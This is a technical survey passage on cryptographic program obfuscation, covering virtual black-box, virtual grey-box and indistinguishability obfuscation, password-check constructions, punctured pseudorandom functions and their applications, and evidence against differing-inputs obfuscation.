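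If φ is unsatisfiable, φ and ψ both always output 0, so S has the same output distribution on each and a matching pair exists. If φ is satisfiable, the two formulas compute different functions. The programs S outputs for them then also compute different functions, so they never match. Checking the proof takes two runs of S, and S is efficient even when the obfuscator is not.

The full theorem holds even if the simulator's and obfuscator's distributions differ by a statistical distance of up to 1/10. The simulator's output distributions are then at most 1/5 apart for two equivalent formulas and almost 4/5 apart or more for two inequivalent ones. Earlier results in complexity theory imply that such a gap would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of problem classes above NP, to its second level, which few researchers expect. Since efficient iO is also best-possible, the same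 conclusion holds for efficient iO with statistical security. An efficient obfuscator for general programs therefore has to rely on problems that are hard only for adversaries with limited computing time.

Goldwasser and Rothblum could not rule out that ordinary kind of iO, but they showed that it fails when programs may query a random oracle R. A password check for w can contain a random string r in the clear along with the value R(w, r). On input x, it queries R(x, r) and accepts if the answer equals R(w, r). An indistinguishability obfuscator would have to hide r, because the same check with a different r has the same size and function. But the obfuscator is given R(w, r) and not w, so the obfuscated program has to query R(x, r) on nearly every input x. An adversary who runs the program and watches its queries therefore sees r.

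This is weaker evidence than the result on formulas. Real programs have no oracle calls for an adversary to watch, and an obfuscator might hide the step where a program computes a hash. Goldwasser and Rothblum argued that an obfuscator would have to hide such steps. Even obfuscating every possible password check would require a way to conceal complicated internal computations, which they thought would take significant progress.

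### Password checks as virtual black boxes

A login program with a password w computes a point function, which outputs 1 on the input w and 0 on everything else. Barak and colleagues named point functions as an example of a class small enough for VBB obfuscation to remain possible. If a password check is VBB-obfuscated, an attacker who steals the program can do little more with it than guess passwords and see whether it accepts them. A password from a list of the million most common ones is still unsafe, because the attacker can find it in at most a million runs.

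Diffie and Hellman's login system, which stores f(w) for a one-way function f, doesn't achieve this. Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, explained why several standard tools fail. A one-way function may reveal the first bit of w, as long as recovering all of w stays hard. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a longer random-looking string, hides the seed only if it is random, and people don't choose passwords at random. A commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, hides too much for this purpose. Nobody should be able to tell a commitment to all zeros from one to all ones, but a login program has to let anyone check whether the password is all zeros.

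*Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (Canetti, 1997) had already proposed a solution, a kind of hash function that uses fresh randomness each time and reveals no partial information about its input. To hide a password w, the program's owner picks a random generator r of a suitable group of prime order and stores r and rʷ. On input x, the program computes rˣ and accepts if the result equals rʷ. The same password gives a different stored pair each time.

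The security of Canetti's construction depends on a strengthened form of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. In the ordinary form, g is a generator, a and b are random exponents, and no efficient algorithm given gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random group element. The stronger form requires this to hold whenever a is drawn from a distribution, uniform or not, that gives each value only a negligible probability.

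The simulator for this scheme carries a list of the passwords that are exposed to a given adversary, meaning that the adversary behaves noticeably differently on the password's stored pair than on a pair made from a random password. Any adversary can have some exposed passwords, because it can contain a list of guesses and run the program on each. But there can be only polynomially many, because otherwise a password drawn uniformly from them would be unpredictable enough for the assumption to apply, and the adversary would break that assumption. The simulator can therefore submit every exposed password to the black box. If the box accepts one, the simulator knows w and can build the real program. Otherwise, it gives the adversary a program for a random password, which produces almost the same behaviour.

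This guarantee is slightly weaker than the VBB definition in the 2001 paper. The simulator matches the adversary only to within a chosen accuracy, such as 1/n³, and a better match requires a larger simulator. It also needs the list as advice, and Wee did not know how to compute that list efficiently from the adversary's code. He argued that neither limitation is serious. The 2001 impossibility proof also covers the version with limited accuracy, so the positive result for point functions uses a definition that some programs still cannot meet.

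Ben Lynn, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai (2004) gave the simplest construction, which uses a random oracle R. To check for a password w, the program stores R(w) and accepts an input x if R(x) = R(w). Since R(w) is a random string, an adversary learns nothing from it without querying R on w. They extended this to programs that accept several passwords, return a stored message when given the right password, or enforce more complex access rules. The proof no longer applies once a real hash function replaces the oracle.

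Wee replaced the oracle with an efficiently computable permutation π of the n-bit strings. He made the very strong assumption that every efficient algorithm can invert π on only polynomially many inputs. An ordinary one-way permutation on 128-bit strings could be easy to invert on as many as 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ inputs, because these are a tiny fraction of the total. That would be unacceptable for a password check, since the VBB definition has to hold for every password.

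The program stores 3n random strings of n bits each, and one further bit for each string. To compute these bits, the owner applies π repeatedly to get the sequence w, π(w), π(π(w)) and so on. Each stored bit is the parity of the number of positions where one string in this sequence and the corresponding random string both have a 1. On input x, the program recomputes the 3n bits from x and accepts if they all match the stored bits. A wrong password matches each bit with probability 1/2, so it passes with probability 2⁻³ⁿ. There are fewer than 2²ⁿ pairs of a correct and a wrong password, so with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ no wrong password works for any w.

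The stored bits look random to a limited adversary. An adversary that could distinguish them from random bits for many passwords could be used to invert π on many inputs. The list of exposed passwords is therefore short, as in Canetti's scheme, and the simulator can use it in the same way.

Wee showed that a truly random permutation satisfies his assumption and that something similar is unavoidable, but he did not claim that the assumption was reasonable. The second result, which he credited to Luca Trevisan, concerns circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1. Trying every input takes about 2ᵛ runs for a circuit with v input bits. The result is about what would follow if an algorithm needed only 2 to the power o(v) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the circuit's size, where o(v) grows more slowly than v.

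Some passwords are all zeros except for the first ℓ bits, with ℓ slightly larger than log n. If ℓ is chosen carefully, there are more such passwords than anyone can guess in polynomial time, but the new algorithm still runs in polynomial time on circuits with ℓ inputs. An attacker can fix the known zeros in the obfuscated program, set the first bit to 1 and use the algorithm to check whether the program accepts any input. It does only if the first bit of the password is 1, so the attacker learns that bit. Someone with only black-box access can hardly do better than a coin toss. So even a password check can be obfuscated only if no algorithm can decide whether a circuit accepts any input much faster than brute force.

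Much of the need for a stronger assumption comes from requiring that every password be safe. Wee noted that the constructions of Canetti, Micciancio and Reingold in 1998 and Dodis and Smith in 2005 needed only standard collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Their guarantees, however, held only on average over passwords drawn from a sufficiently unpredictable distribution.

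### Virtual grey boxes

A server stores many password checks, and some are related because people reuse passwords with small changes. VBB security for a single program does not automatically hold against an attacker who has several related programs. Bitansky and Canetti reported that if point functions can be obfuscated at all, some secure obfuscators for them become insecure when the attacker has enough copies. Nobody had proved that any known construction avoided this problem.

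The difficulty is that one cracked password helps with the next. An attacker who discovers that the first password is "maple41" might then try "maple42" on the second program, so the simulator's list of guesses depends on what it has already found. For t programs, the number of passwords that might matter grows like n to a power proportional to t. If t is fixed, that number is polynomial in n, and an efficient simulator can hold the whole list. If t grows with n, the list is too long.

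Nir Bitansky and Ran Canetti solved this by weakening the definition. In virtual grey-box (VGB) obfuscation, the simulator has unlimited computing time but can still make only polynomially many queries to the black box. It can therefore compute each list of passwords when it needs one, instead of storing a list for every situation. It starts with the passwords that matter when nothing is known and tries them on all the programs. If any work, it uses them to compute a new list and tries again. When a round finds nothing new, it gives the adversary the programs it has worked out and random ones in place of the rest. With t programs there are at most t successful rounds, so the number of queries stays polynomial.

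They proved that Canetti's 1997 construction is secure in this sense for any polynomial number of related passwords. The proof needs an even stronger version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, one that covers many exponents at once. These exponents may depend on one another as long as no single value is likely to appear among them. As evidence for the assumption, they showed that it holds against algorithms that combine group elements without exploiting how those elements are represented.

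Bitansky and Canetti also described iO as a black-box definition. An obfuscator satisfies iO exactly when every efficient adversary has a simulator with unlimited time and queries. This simulator can query the black box on every input, find the first circuit of the right size with those outputs, obfuscate it and run the adversary on the result. iO ensures that the adversary behaves almost the same as it would on the obfuscated original. Conversely, two programs with the same function give the simulator identical answers, so the adversary it simulates can't tell them apart. The three definitions therefore differ only in the simulator's resources.

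| Definition | Simulator's computing time | Simulator's queries | Obfuscator for all circuits, as of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual black box | polynomial | polynomial | impossible |
| Virtual grey box | unlimited | polynomial | unknown |
| Indistinguishability | unlimited | unlimited | unknown |

VGB security is useful when unlimited computing time doesn't help to learn the program from a few queries. For example, if a program checks a 128-bit password, each failed guess eliminates only one of 2¹²⁸ candidates, however much computation is done between guesses. VGB security gives almost no protection to most cryptographic programs. If a program encrypts with a 128-bit key, a few inputs and outputs usually determine the key, and the simulator can find it by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A VGB-obfuscated copy could then reveal the key without violating the definition. VGB obfuscation is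 therefore not enough for Diffie and Hellman's plan to publish an obfuscated encryption program, or for homomorphic encryption.

The 2001 proof doesn't rule out VGB obfuscation of all circuits, because it hides the string α by encrypting it, and a simulator with unlimited time can break the encryption. The version for Turing machines uses no encryption and relies only on random strings that nobody can guess, so it also rules out VGB obfuscation of all Turing machines.

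The weaker definition also helped researchers achieve the stronger one. A digital locker is a program that returns a message m when given the key k and returns nothing useful otherwise. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* (2008), Canetti and Dakdouk proposed digital lockers as a strong form of symmetric encryption for keys that are far from random, such as passwords. An attacker should have to search for the key by brute force to learn anything about the message.

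One can build a locker from ordinary password checks. The first check accepts k. Each bit of m then has its own check, which accepts k if the bit is 1 and some other random string if it is 0. For the message 101, the second and fourth checks accept k and the third doesn't, so the holder of k can read off the message. These checks contain related secrets, which is the situation VGB security covers. Bitansky and Canetti proved that this locker meets the full VBB definition, with the same limited accuracy as before, even if the message depends on the key. Earlier proofs required the message and key to be independent.

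### What a user could rely on in 2012

In 2012, no general method for obfuscating ordinary programs had a security proof. Canetti's construction could protect a password check or a digital locker, but its security relied on a little-tested assumption about Diffie–Hellman groups. The methods of Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai handled more complex access rules, but their proofs needed a random oracle. Cryptographers had also obfuscated a few other specific programs, including one that converts messages encrypted for one person into messages encrypted for another. Hohenberger, Rothblum, shelat and Vaikuntanathan obfuscated that program in 2007 and proved their method secure under a definition designed for cryptographic uses.

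The methods for password checks also required the owner to supply the password in plain form, so they could not take an arbitrary program that computed a point function and hide how it worked. A general indistinguishability obfuscator could have done so. Given enough padding, its output would have been as secure as Canetti's construction, because the best-possible guarantee covers every program of the same size and function, including that construction. But nobody had a candidate for such an obfuscator, and for most other programs nobody could name a secret that it would certainly hide. Barak and colleagues had suggested a stronger definition, differing-inputs obfuscation, which also covers some pairs of programs with different functions, but nobody knew how to achieve that either.

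## 2013 to 2014: how indistinguishability obfuscation became useful

To prove with iO that an obfuscated program hides its key, the owner seemed to need a second program with the same size and function that didn't reveal the key. Barak raises the objection that an owner who had such a program could publish it instead. His holiday program, which decrypts only the emails about one project, needs the decryption key to work, and an equivalent program that keeps the key safe is hard to imagine.

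Two papers changed this. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) gave the first candidate obfuscator for general programs, though the assumption behind it later failed. *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Waters and Sahai, 2013) then gave a general method for building cryptography from iO. In this method, the second program appears only in the security proof, so it doesn't have to be a program anyone could publish and use.

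### A key with one value missing

The method needs a pseudorandom function whose key can be cut. A puncturable pseudorandom function F comes with an efficient procedure that takes a key K and a point x\* and returns a punctured key K{x\*}. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every input x other than x\*, the punctured key gives the same value F(K, x) as the full key.
- An adversary chooses x\*, and K is then drawn at random. No efficient adversary that holds K{x\*} can tell F(K, x\*) from a random string of the same length.

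Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had already published a suitable function in 1986, and *Notes for Lecture 4* (Zhandry and Tran, 2016) explains how to puncture it. The construction uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches λ random bits into 2λ random-looking bits, where λ is the security parameter. G₀(s) and G₁(s) are the two halves of G(s). The key K is the value at the root of a binary tree, and a node with value s has a left child with value G₀(s) and a right child with value G₁(s). The bits of x give a path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and F(K, x) is the value at the end of that path. The whole tree is far too large to write down, but computing F(K, x) takes only one run of G per bit of x.

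To puncture the key at x\*, the owner gives out only the values of the nodes that branch off the route to x\*. For three-bit inputs and x\* = 010, the route passes through nodes 0 and 01 and ends at 010, so the punctured key consists of the values at nodes 1, 00 and 011. The value at node 1 gives the four outputs for inputs that begin with 1, the value at 00 gives the outputs for 000 and 001, and the value at 011 is the output for 011, so only the output for 010 is missing. With 256-bit inputs and λ = 128, the punctured key contains 256 values of 128 bits each, or 4 kilobytes.

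The missing value looks random because G is secure. An adversary with the punctured key doesn't know K, so the two halves of G(K) look like independent random strings. The punctured key contains one half. The other lies on the route to x\*, and because the adversary never sees it, it works as a random seed for the next level. Repeating this argument at every level shows that the value at x\* looks random. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, so puncturable functions need no further assumption. They remain a standard tool. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) uses a version in which the owner can remove a whole set of points at once.

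### Public-key encryption from an obfuscated program

Waters and Sahai's encryption scheme carries out Diffie and Hellman's 1976 plan, in which the receiver publishes an obfuscated program that encrypts with a secret key. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* show that this would be easy with an ideal obfuscator, because black-box access to the program would only let an attacker encrypt messages of its choice, which a good private-key scheme already withstands. With iO, the designer has to choose a program that allows security to be proved.

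Some private-key schemes fail however good the obfuscator is. The scheme from the 2001 proof, extended from single bits to a message m, outputs (r, F(K, r) ⊕ m) for a random string r. Suppose the receiver publishes a program that takes m and r and returns this pair. An eavesdropper who intercepts a ciphertext can read r and run the program on r and the all-zero message. The output contains F(K, r), which the eavesdropper can XOR with the second part of the ciphertext to recover m.

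Waters and Sahai avoided this by keeping r out of the ciphertext:

- The receiver draws a key K and publishes an obfuscated copy of a program P. On a message m and a λ-bit string r, P computes t = G(r), which has 2λ bits, and outputs (t, F(K, t) ⊕ m).
- To encrypt m, the sender draws a random r, runs the published program on m and r, and sends the output.
- To decrypt, the receiver uses K to compute F(K, t) and removes the mask.

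An eavesdropper now sees t, but the program accepts only r, and finding r from t requires inverting G. This stops the earlier attack but not attacks on the code itself, which contains K in scrambled form. An adversary who extracted K, or found a way to run the inner step F(K, ·) directly on t, could read every message. The proof has to rule out all such attacks using only the iO guarantee.

### The proof

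The proof concerns one ciphertext, (t\*, F(K, t\*) ⊕ m\*), where t\* = G(r\*). It changes the published program and the ciphertext in small steps until the ciphertext contains no information about m\*. If no efficient adversary can detect any single step, none can detect the overall change. For λ = 128, r\* has 128 bits and t\* has 256.

1. Replace t\* with a truly random 256-bit string. The published program doesn't depend on r\*, so the adversary's only information about r\* comes from t\*. Noticing the change would therefore mean distinguishing an output of G from a random string. This step uses the security of the pseudorandom generator.
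2. Replace K in the published program with the punctured key K{t\*}. G has 2¹²⁸ inputs and so at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, but there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. A random t\* is therefore an output of G with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If it isn't one, no choice of r ever makes the program compute F(K, t\*), which is the only value the punctured key lacks. The old and new programs then give the same output on every input. After padding to equal size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable. This step uses iO.
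3. Replace the mask F(K, t\*) in the ciphertext with a random string. Suppose an adversary noticed. Then anyone given K{t\*} and a string that is either F(K, t\*) or random could build the program from K{t\*}, obfuscate it, mask m\* with the string and watch how the adversary reacts. That would break the second condition on puncturable functions, so this step uses the security of F at the punctured point.

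A message masked with a random string that appears nowhere else is itself a random string, so the final ciphertext is equally likely to have come from any message. This last point needs no assumption.

To compare two messages m₀ and m₁, Zhandry and Tran make the three changes with m₀ in the ciphertext, replace it with m₁, and undo the changes in reverse order. Let ε_G, ε_O and ε_F be the largest advantages of any efficient adversary against the generator, the obfuscator and the punctured function. The adversary's probability of outputting 1 differs between the two messages by at most 2(ε_G + ε_O + ε_F + 2⁻¹²⁸), which is negligible. The adversary can choose the two messages after reading the published program, because t\* doesn't depend on the message.

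The argument applies iO only to programs that compute the same function, but it still shows that K cannot be extracted from the published program. Anyone who extracted K could decrypt, and the proof rules out decryption by anyone who wasn't given the key.

It also deals with Barak's objection. The program with K{t\*} lacks part of the key and almost certainly works as well as the original, so the receiver could publish it. But that would protect only a ciphertext that begins with t\*, and no sender produces one, because real ciphertexts begin with G(r) for some r and t\* is not an output of G. A program punctured at G(r) would fail for a sender who chose r. The proof can still use the program punctured at t\*, because the security of G means that the adversary cannot tell a real ciphertext from one that begins with t\*.

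The guarantee is specific to this program. The 2001 paper had constructed private-key schemes whose keys anyone can extract from any working encryption program, so iO can't hide those keys. Waters and Sahai succeeded because they built their scheme around a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key can be altered so that it no longer reveals the function's output at a chosen input.

### Adding a branch that changes nothing

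Unlike in the proof above, the program often reaches the punctured point, and puncturing the key would then change an output. The solution is to store the missing value in the program and add a branch that uses it.

The encryption proof in the lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II* first changes the program while t\* is still an output of G. It punctures the key at t\*, stores z\* = F(K, t\*) in the program and adds a line that uses z\* as the mask whenever t = t\*. The program's outputs stay the same, so iO hides the change. The proof then replaces t\* with a random string. The added line will now almost certainly never run, so z\* can be removed from it, and iO hides this change too. The program then contains no information about F(K, t\*), so the mask can be replaced with a random one.

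Waters and Sahai call the general method punctured programming, which they describe as surgically removing key elements from a program without changing its input-output behaviour. The designer finds the one input on which an attacker has to succeed and adds a branch that returns a stored answer for it. Puncturing the key at that input removes all information about the answer from the rest of the program, so the stored answer can be replaced with a random one. Researchers later used a punctured key to hide a backdoor.

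Digital signatures are a good example, because there the program must handle the punctured point correctly. The signature on a message m is F(K, m), which can be as short as 128 bits. The public verification program takes m and a claimed signature σ and accepts if f(σ) = f(F(K, m)), where f is a one-way function. Suppose an attacker announces a message m\* and then tries to forge its signature after seeing signatures on other messages. The proof takes three steps:

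- Puncture the key at m\* and store z = f(F(K, m\*)) in the verification program, which now compares f(σ) with z when the message is m\*. The program accepts exactly the same signatures as before, so iO hides the change.
- Replace F(K, m\*) with a random string s, so that z = f(s). The punctured key is enough to sign every other message, and the security of F at the punctured point hides the change.
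- A successful forger now has to find a string that f maps to z, for a random s it has never seen. This would invert the one-way function.

The proof covers only attackers who name m\* in advance, since the key has to be punctured at that message. Real forgers can choose their message later. Guessing m\* in the proof removes this restriction, but for n-bit messages the guess is right with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. The obfuscator and the other tools must then be so secure that an adversary's advantage against them stays far below 2⁻ⁿ. Many proofs based on iO rely on this technique, which cryptographers call complexity leveraging.

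### What followed

Waters and Sahai presented iO as a possible hub for cryptography, meaning that most other tools could be built from iO and one-way functions. Researchers built many of these tools within about two years.

Functional encryption came first, in the same 2013 paper as the candidate obfuscator. The holder of a master key can issue partial keys, each of which reveals only one function f of an encrypted message. Garg and colleagues achieved this for every function a circuit can compute. The sender encrypts the message under two public keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. A partial key is an obfuscated program that checks the proof, decrypts one of the ciphertexts and returns f of the message. The program computes the same function whichever ciphertext it decrypts, so the security proof can switch between the two secret keys without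 puncturing anything. Barak's holiday program is a case of functional encryption, so iO can support it, though less directly than by publishing an obfuscated copy of the original program.

In the weaker form of security for functional encryption, the attacker must commit to its test messages before seeing any keys. *A Punctured Programming Approach to Adaptively Secure Functional Encryption* (Waters, 2014) used punctured programs to remove this restriction.

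Deniable encryption protects a sender whom someone later forces to reveal the message and the random string used to encrypt it. Waters and Sahai's scheme publishes two obfuscated programs, which Agrawal and Ratnakar M describe in *Deniable Encryption from iO*. The first encrypts a message bit. The second, called Explain, takes a ciphertext and any message bit and returns a fake random string containing a hidden encoding of the ciphertext. If the coercer runs the encryption program on that bit and the fake string, it detects the encoding and outputs the original ciphertext. Honestly chosen strings almost never contain such an encoding, yet no efficient test can distinguish them from fake ones.

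Secure multiparty computation lets several people compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their inputs to each other. Standard protocols can take many rounds of messages, and iO reduced the number of rounds to two. In the first round, everyone commits to an input and some randomness. In the second, everyone publishes obfuscated programs that produce the messages they would have sent in the longer protocol. Each participant can then run these programs to complete the longer protocol alone.

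The encryption trick also works for key exchange. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 protocol lets two people agree on a secret key by publishing one value each, and later work extended this to three people. Dan Boneh and Mark Zhandry used iO to handle larger groups. In the simplest version, a trusted party publishes an obfuscated program that contains K. Each participant i picks a secret seed sᵢ and publishes xᵢ = G(sᵢ). The program takes all the published values and one seed, checks that the seed matches one of the values, and returns the group's shared key, F(K, x₁…xₙ). In the proof, the xᵢ are replaced with random strings that almost certainly have no seeds. The program then never returns the value of F at that point, so the proof can puncture K there and replace the shared key with a random string.

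Some applications use iO without puncturing. A time-lock puzzle hides a string s until someone has computed for a chosen number of steps T, however many processors they use. *Program Obfuscation II* builds one by obfuscating a program that idles for T steps and then outputs s. The proof assumes that some yes-or-no computation M really needs T steps in sequence, and it compares the puzzle's program with a second one that runs M and outputs s only if the answer is yes. If the answer is yes, the two programs compute the same function, so by iO a fast solver of the puzzle would also find s in the second program. If the answer is no, the second program computes the same function as one that doesn't contain s, so no efficient solver can find s. Running the solver on the second program would therefore reveal M's answer in much less than T steps, which contradicts the assumption. The puzzle also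 requires obfuscated programs whose size doesn't grow with their running time, which researchers built from iO for circuits in 2015.

### One-way functions from a weaker assumption

Almost all these applications assume one-way functions as well as iO, because iO alone doesn't imply that one-way functions exist. One exception is witness encryption, in which a sender encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to a puzzle can read it. The ciphertext can be an obfuscated program that returns the message only when given a correct solution. If the puzzle has no solution, this program behaves exactly like one that never returns anything, so iO hides the message. The security definition covers only puzzles without a solution, so iO is enough.

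In 2014, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues showed in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that a much weaker assumption can replace one-way functions. They assumed that for some problem in NP, every efficient randomised algorithm makes mistakes at all but finitely many input lengths. This is only slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns the hardest instances of a problem, which may be rare and difficult to find, whereas a one-way function needs instances that are easy to generate at random but hard to solve. In general, nobody knows how to get from the first kind of hardness to the second, but an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator makes it possible.

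The basic argument takes up Goldwasser and Rothblum's idea of comparing an obfuscated formula with an obfuscated program that always outputs 0. Let Z be that program and O an obfuscator that never makes a mistake. Define f(x) = O(Z; x), the result of obfuscating Z with coin tosses x. Suppose some efficient algorithm A could invert f with noticeable probability. It could then be used to decide whether a formula C of the same size as Z is satisfiable, by obfuscating C and asking A for coin tosses that turn Z into the same program:

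- If C is unsatisfiable, it always outputs 0, just like Z. Their obfuscations are indistinguishable, so A succeeds about as often as it would on an obfuscation of Z.
- If C is satisfiable, its obfuscated version outputs 1 on some input. No obfuscation of Z does that, so A always fails.

After enough repetitions, the two cases are easy to tell apart, which decides satisfiability. Since satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, this contradicts the assumption, so f is hard to invert.

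This argument fails if the obfuscator occasionally changes a program's function. Rare coin tosses might turn Z into a program that outputs 1 on some input, and A could find exactly those coin tosses. Komargodski and colleagues therefore count coin tosses instead of asking whether any exist. They obfuscate Z twice in a row and call the result W. If C is satisfiable, far fewer coin tosses lead to W from an obfuscated copy of C than from an obfuscated copy of Z. If C is unsatisfiable, the obfuscated copies of C and Z are indistinguishable, so an efficient procedure for estimating these numbers must give about the same answer for both.

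To estimate the numbers, Komargodski and colleagues define a new function that outputs an obfuscated copy of Z, a second obfuscation of that copy made with a string of coin tosses x, a random hash function h, and the first k bits of h(x). Each additional bit of the hash roughly halves the number of strings that fit, so the largest k at which an inverter still succeeds gives an estimate. An efficient inverter for the new function would therefore decide satisfiability, so none exists under the assumption.

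Deniable encryption and the other constructions based on iO and one-way functions thus need only iO and the worst-case assumption. If iO exists, the result also rules out Pessiland, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some problems are hard on random instances but one-way functions don't exist. Both conclusions depend on iO existing, because the theorem uses iO to construct the one-way function.

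### Tasks for which one-way functions and iO are not enough

Homomorphic encryption is harder to get from iO. Cryptographers had imagined obfuscating a program that decrypts two bits, applies a logical operation and encrypts the result, using randomness computed from its inputs by a pseudorandom function. Virtual black-box obfuscation would make this secure immediately. With iO, the proof has to replace the program with one that ignores its inputs and always encrypts 0, and so doesn't contain the secret key. Because the two programs compute different functions, the proof can only make this change one input at a time, puncturing the pseudorandom function at each.

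If ciphertexts have c bits, there are 2²ᶜ pairs and therefore 2²ᶜ rounds of changes. The adversary's advantage in each round must be much smaller than 2⁻²ᶜ for the total to stay negligible. Larger security parameters can achieve this for the obfuscator and the pseudorandom function if both are strong enough to start with. No ordinary encryption scheme can be that secure, because an attacker can encrypt 0 once and compare the result with the ciphertext it wants to read. The two match with probability at least 2⁻ᶜ if the ciphertext contains 0, and never if it contains 1. Longer ciphertexts don't help, because they also increase the number of rounds.

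*Program Obfuscation II* gets around this with lossy encryption, which has a second kind of public key. Lossy keys look like real ones, but under them encryptions of 0 and 1 have exactly the same distribution. The proof replaces the real key with a lossy one. Changing an encrypted bit then gives the adversary no advantage at all, however many times the proof makes such a change. The scheme also needs a separate obfuscated program for each layer of gates, and each program encrypts its results under a new key, so the owner has to fix the maximum depth of the computation in advance.

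Building fully homomorphic encryption from iO seems to require more than one-way functions. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan described an imaginary world with shared functions that every program can call, in which iO and one-way permutations exist but fully homomorphic encryption doesn't. A similar barrier applies to collision-resistant hash functions. These results rule out only constructions that treat the obfuscator and the one-way function as black boxes. That still includes many constructions, because the obfuscated programs may themselves call the one-way function, as they do in punctured programming.

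## 2013 to 2016: stronger definitions undone by auxiliary information

A security proof can use iO only to swap two programs that agree on every input. In many proofs the two programs differ on some input, but finding that input would require forging a signature or inverting a one-way function. Barak and colleagues had defined differing-inputs obfuscation (diO) for this case in 2001. Cryptographers returned to it in 2013 and soon found strong evidence that its general form cannot exist.

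### The definition

A differing-inputs obfuscator hides which of two programs it obfuscated if no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ. For example, let f be a one-way function and let y = f(w) for a random w. One program accepts x if f(x) = y, and another of the same size rejects everything. They differ on w, so iO gives no guarantee about them. But finding an input on which they differ means inverting f, so under diO no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated copies apart.

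For any fixed pair of programs, an algorithm could simply have a differing input written into it. The definition therefore uses a sampler, an efficient randomised algorithm that outputs two circuits C₀ and C₁ and a string aux. This string is the auxiliary input. It stands for everything else the adversary may hold, such as keys or ciphertexts that depend on the same secrets as the programs. The definition has two parts:

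- A sampler produces a differing-inputs family if every efficient algorithm that receives C₀, C₁ and aux has only a negligible probability of finding an x with C₀(x) ≠ C₁(x).
- An obfuscator O is secure for that family if, for every efficient D, the difference |Pr[D(O(C₀), aux) = 1] − Pr[D(O(C₁), aux) = 1]| is negligible.

A general-purpose diO is secure for every differing-inputs family. It is also an indistinguishability obfuscator, because two programs that compute the same function have no differing input to find.

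In 2014, Boyle, Chung and Pass stated the same idea as its contrapositive in *On Extractability Obfuscation*. If an adversary can tell the two obfuscated programs apart, an efficient extractor can use C₀, C₁ and aux to find an input on which the programs differ.

### What diO offered beyond iO

One attraction of differing-inputs obfuscation (diO) was that it could obfuscate Turing machines without first turning them into circuits. A circuit has to be large enough for the longest possible run, so if a program usually stops after a thousand steps but sometimes needs a billion, its circuit has to allow for a billion steps on every input. In *Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Applications*, Ananth, Boneh and colleagues (2013) used diO to obfuscate Turing machines so that the running time depends on the input.

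The construction by Boyle and her co-authors shows why iO was not enough. The owner publishes two homomorphic encryptions of the program, under different keys, and an obfuscated checker. To run the program on x, the user computes on both encryptions and sends the checker the two results with a short proof that they are correct. The checker verifies the proof and decrypts one of the results.

The security argument has to switch the checker from one decryption key to the other. Because the proofs are so short, proofs of false statements exist, although no efficient algorithm can find one. The two checkers would give different outputs on such a proof, so they don't compute the same function, and only diO justifies the switch.

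Boyle and colleagues also introduced functional witness encryption. In their example, someone encrypts the names in a large social network. Anyone who knows a clique of 100 people, all connected to each other, can recover the names in that clique and no others. In general, a person with a solution w to a puzzle learns f(m, w), where m is the encrypted message. This kind of encryption is equivalent to diO:

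- Given diO, the ciphertext is an obfuscated program that contains m and outputs f(m, w) if w is a correct solution.
- Given functional witness encryption, one can obfuscate a program by encrypting it as the message m. Every string counts as a solution, and f runs the program m on the input w.

A third use of diO was functional encryption that stays secure against attackers who choose their test messages after seeing keys. The key for a function f is a signature on f, and a ciphertext for a message m is an obfuscated program that outputs f(m) when given f and a valid signature on it. Waters achieved the same security from iO by puncturing.

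### A program hidden in the auxiliary input

In all these uses the adversary has some auxiliary input, which the general definition allows to be any string that an efficient sampler can produce. In 2014, Garg, Gentry and colleagues described a sampler that puts an obfuscated program in the auxiliary input, in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*.

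The sampler creates a signing key sk and a verification key vk for a digital signature scheme, and picks a collision-resistant hash function H. It then builds three programs:

- C₀ always outputs 0.
- C₁ takes a message m and a signature σ. It outputs 1 if vk accepts σ as a signature on m, and 0 otherwise. (C₀ performs the same check but ignores the result, so the two have the same form.)
- C\* takes a program C with a one-bit output. It computes m = H(C), signs m with sk to get σ, runs C on (m, σ) and returns the answer.

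The auxiliary input is an obfuscated copy of C\*. An adversary who receives an obfuscation of C₀ or C₁ feeds it to this copy, which runs it on a valid signed message. C₀ and C₁ differ on that message, and the copy returns 0 for C₀ and 1 for C₁. The attack always works, whatever obfuscator produced the program.

C₀ and C₁ differ only on valid signed messages, so the sampler's output is a differing-inputs family only if the adversary can't get a signed message out of C\*. The hash function prevents the adversary from getting one. If C\* always used the same message, an adversary could recover its signature by submitting one program that outputs the first bit of σ, another that outputs the second bit, and so on. A 2,048-bit signature would take 2,048 queries. With the hash, each program runs on a different message, so the adversary learns only one bit about each signature and can't recover a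 whole signature.

Garg and colleagues proved that this works against adversaries with only black-box access to C\*. Suppose such an adversary makes q queries and outputs a valid signed message with probability ε. A forger can use it to forge signatures by picking one of the q queries at random, answering it with a random bit, and answering the others correctly with signatures requested from the real signer. With probability 1/q, the chosen query is the only one that could involve the message the adversary ends up signing, and the random bit is right half the time. When both hold and the adversary succeeds, its output is a valid signature on a message the forger never asked the signer to sign. This happens with probability at least ε/(2q), minus a negligible amount for hash collisions. Since the signature scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible.

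### Implausible but not impossible

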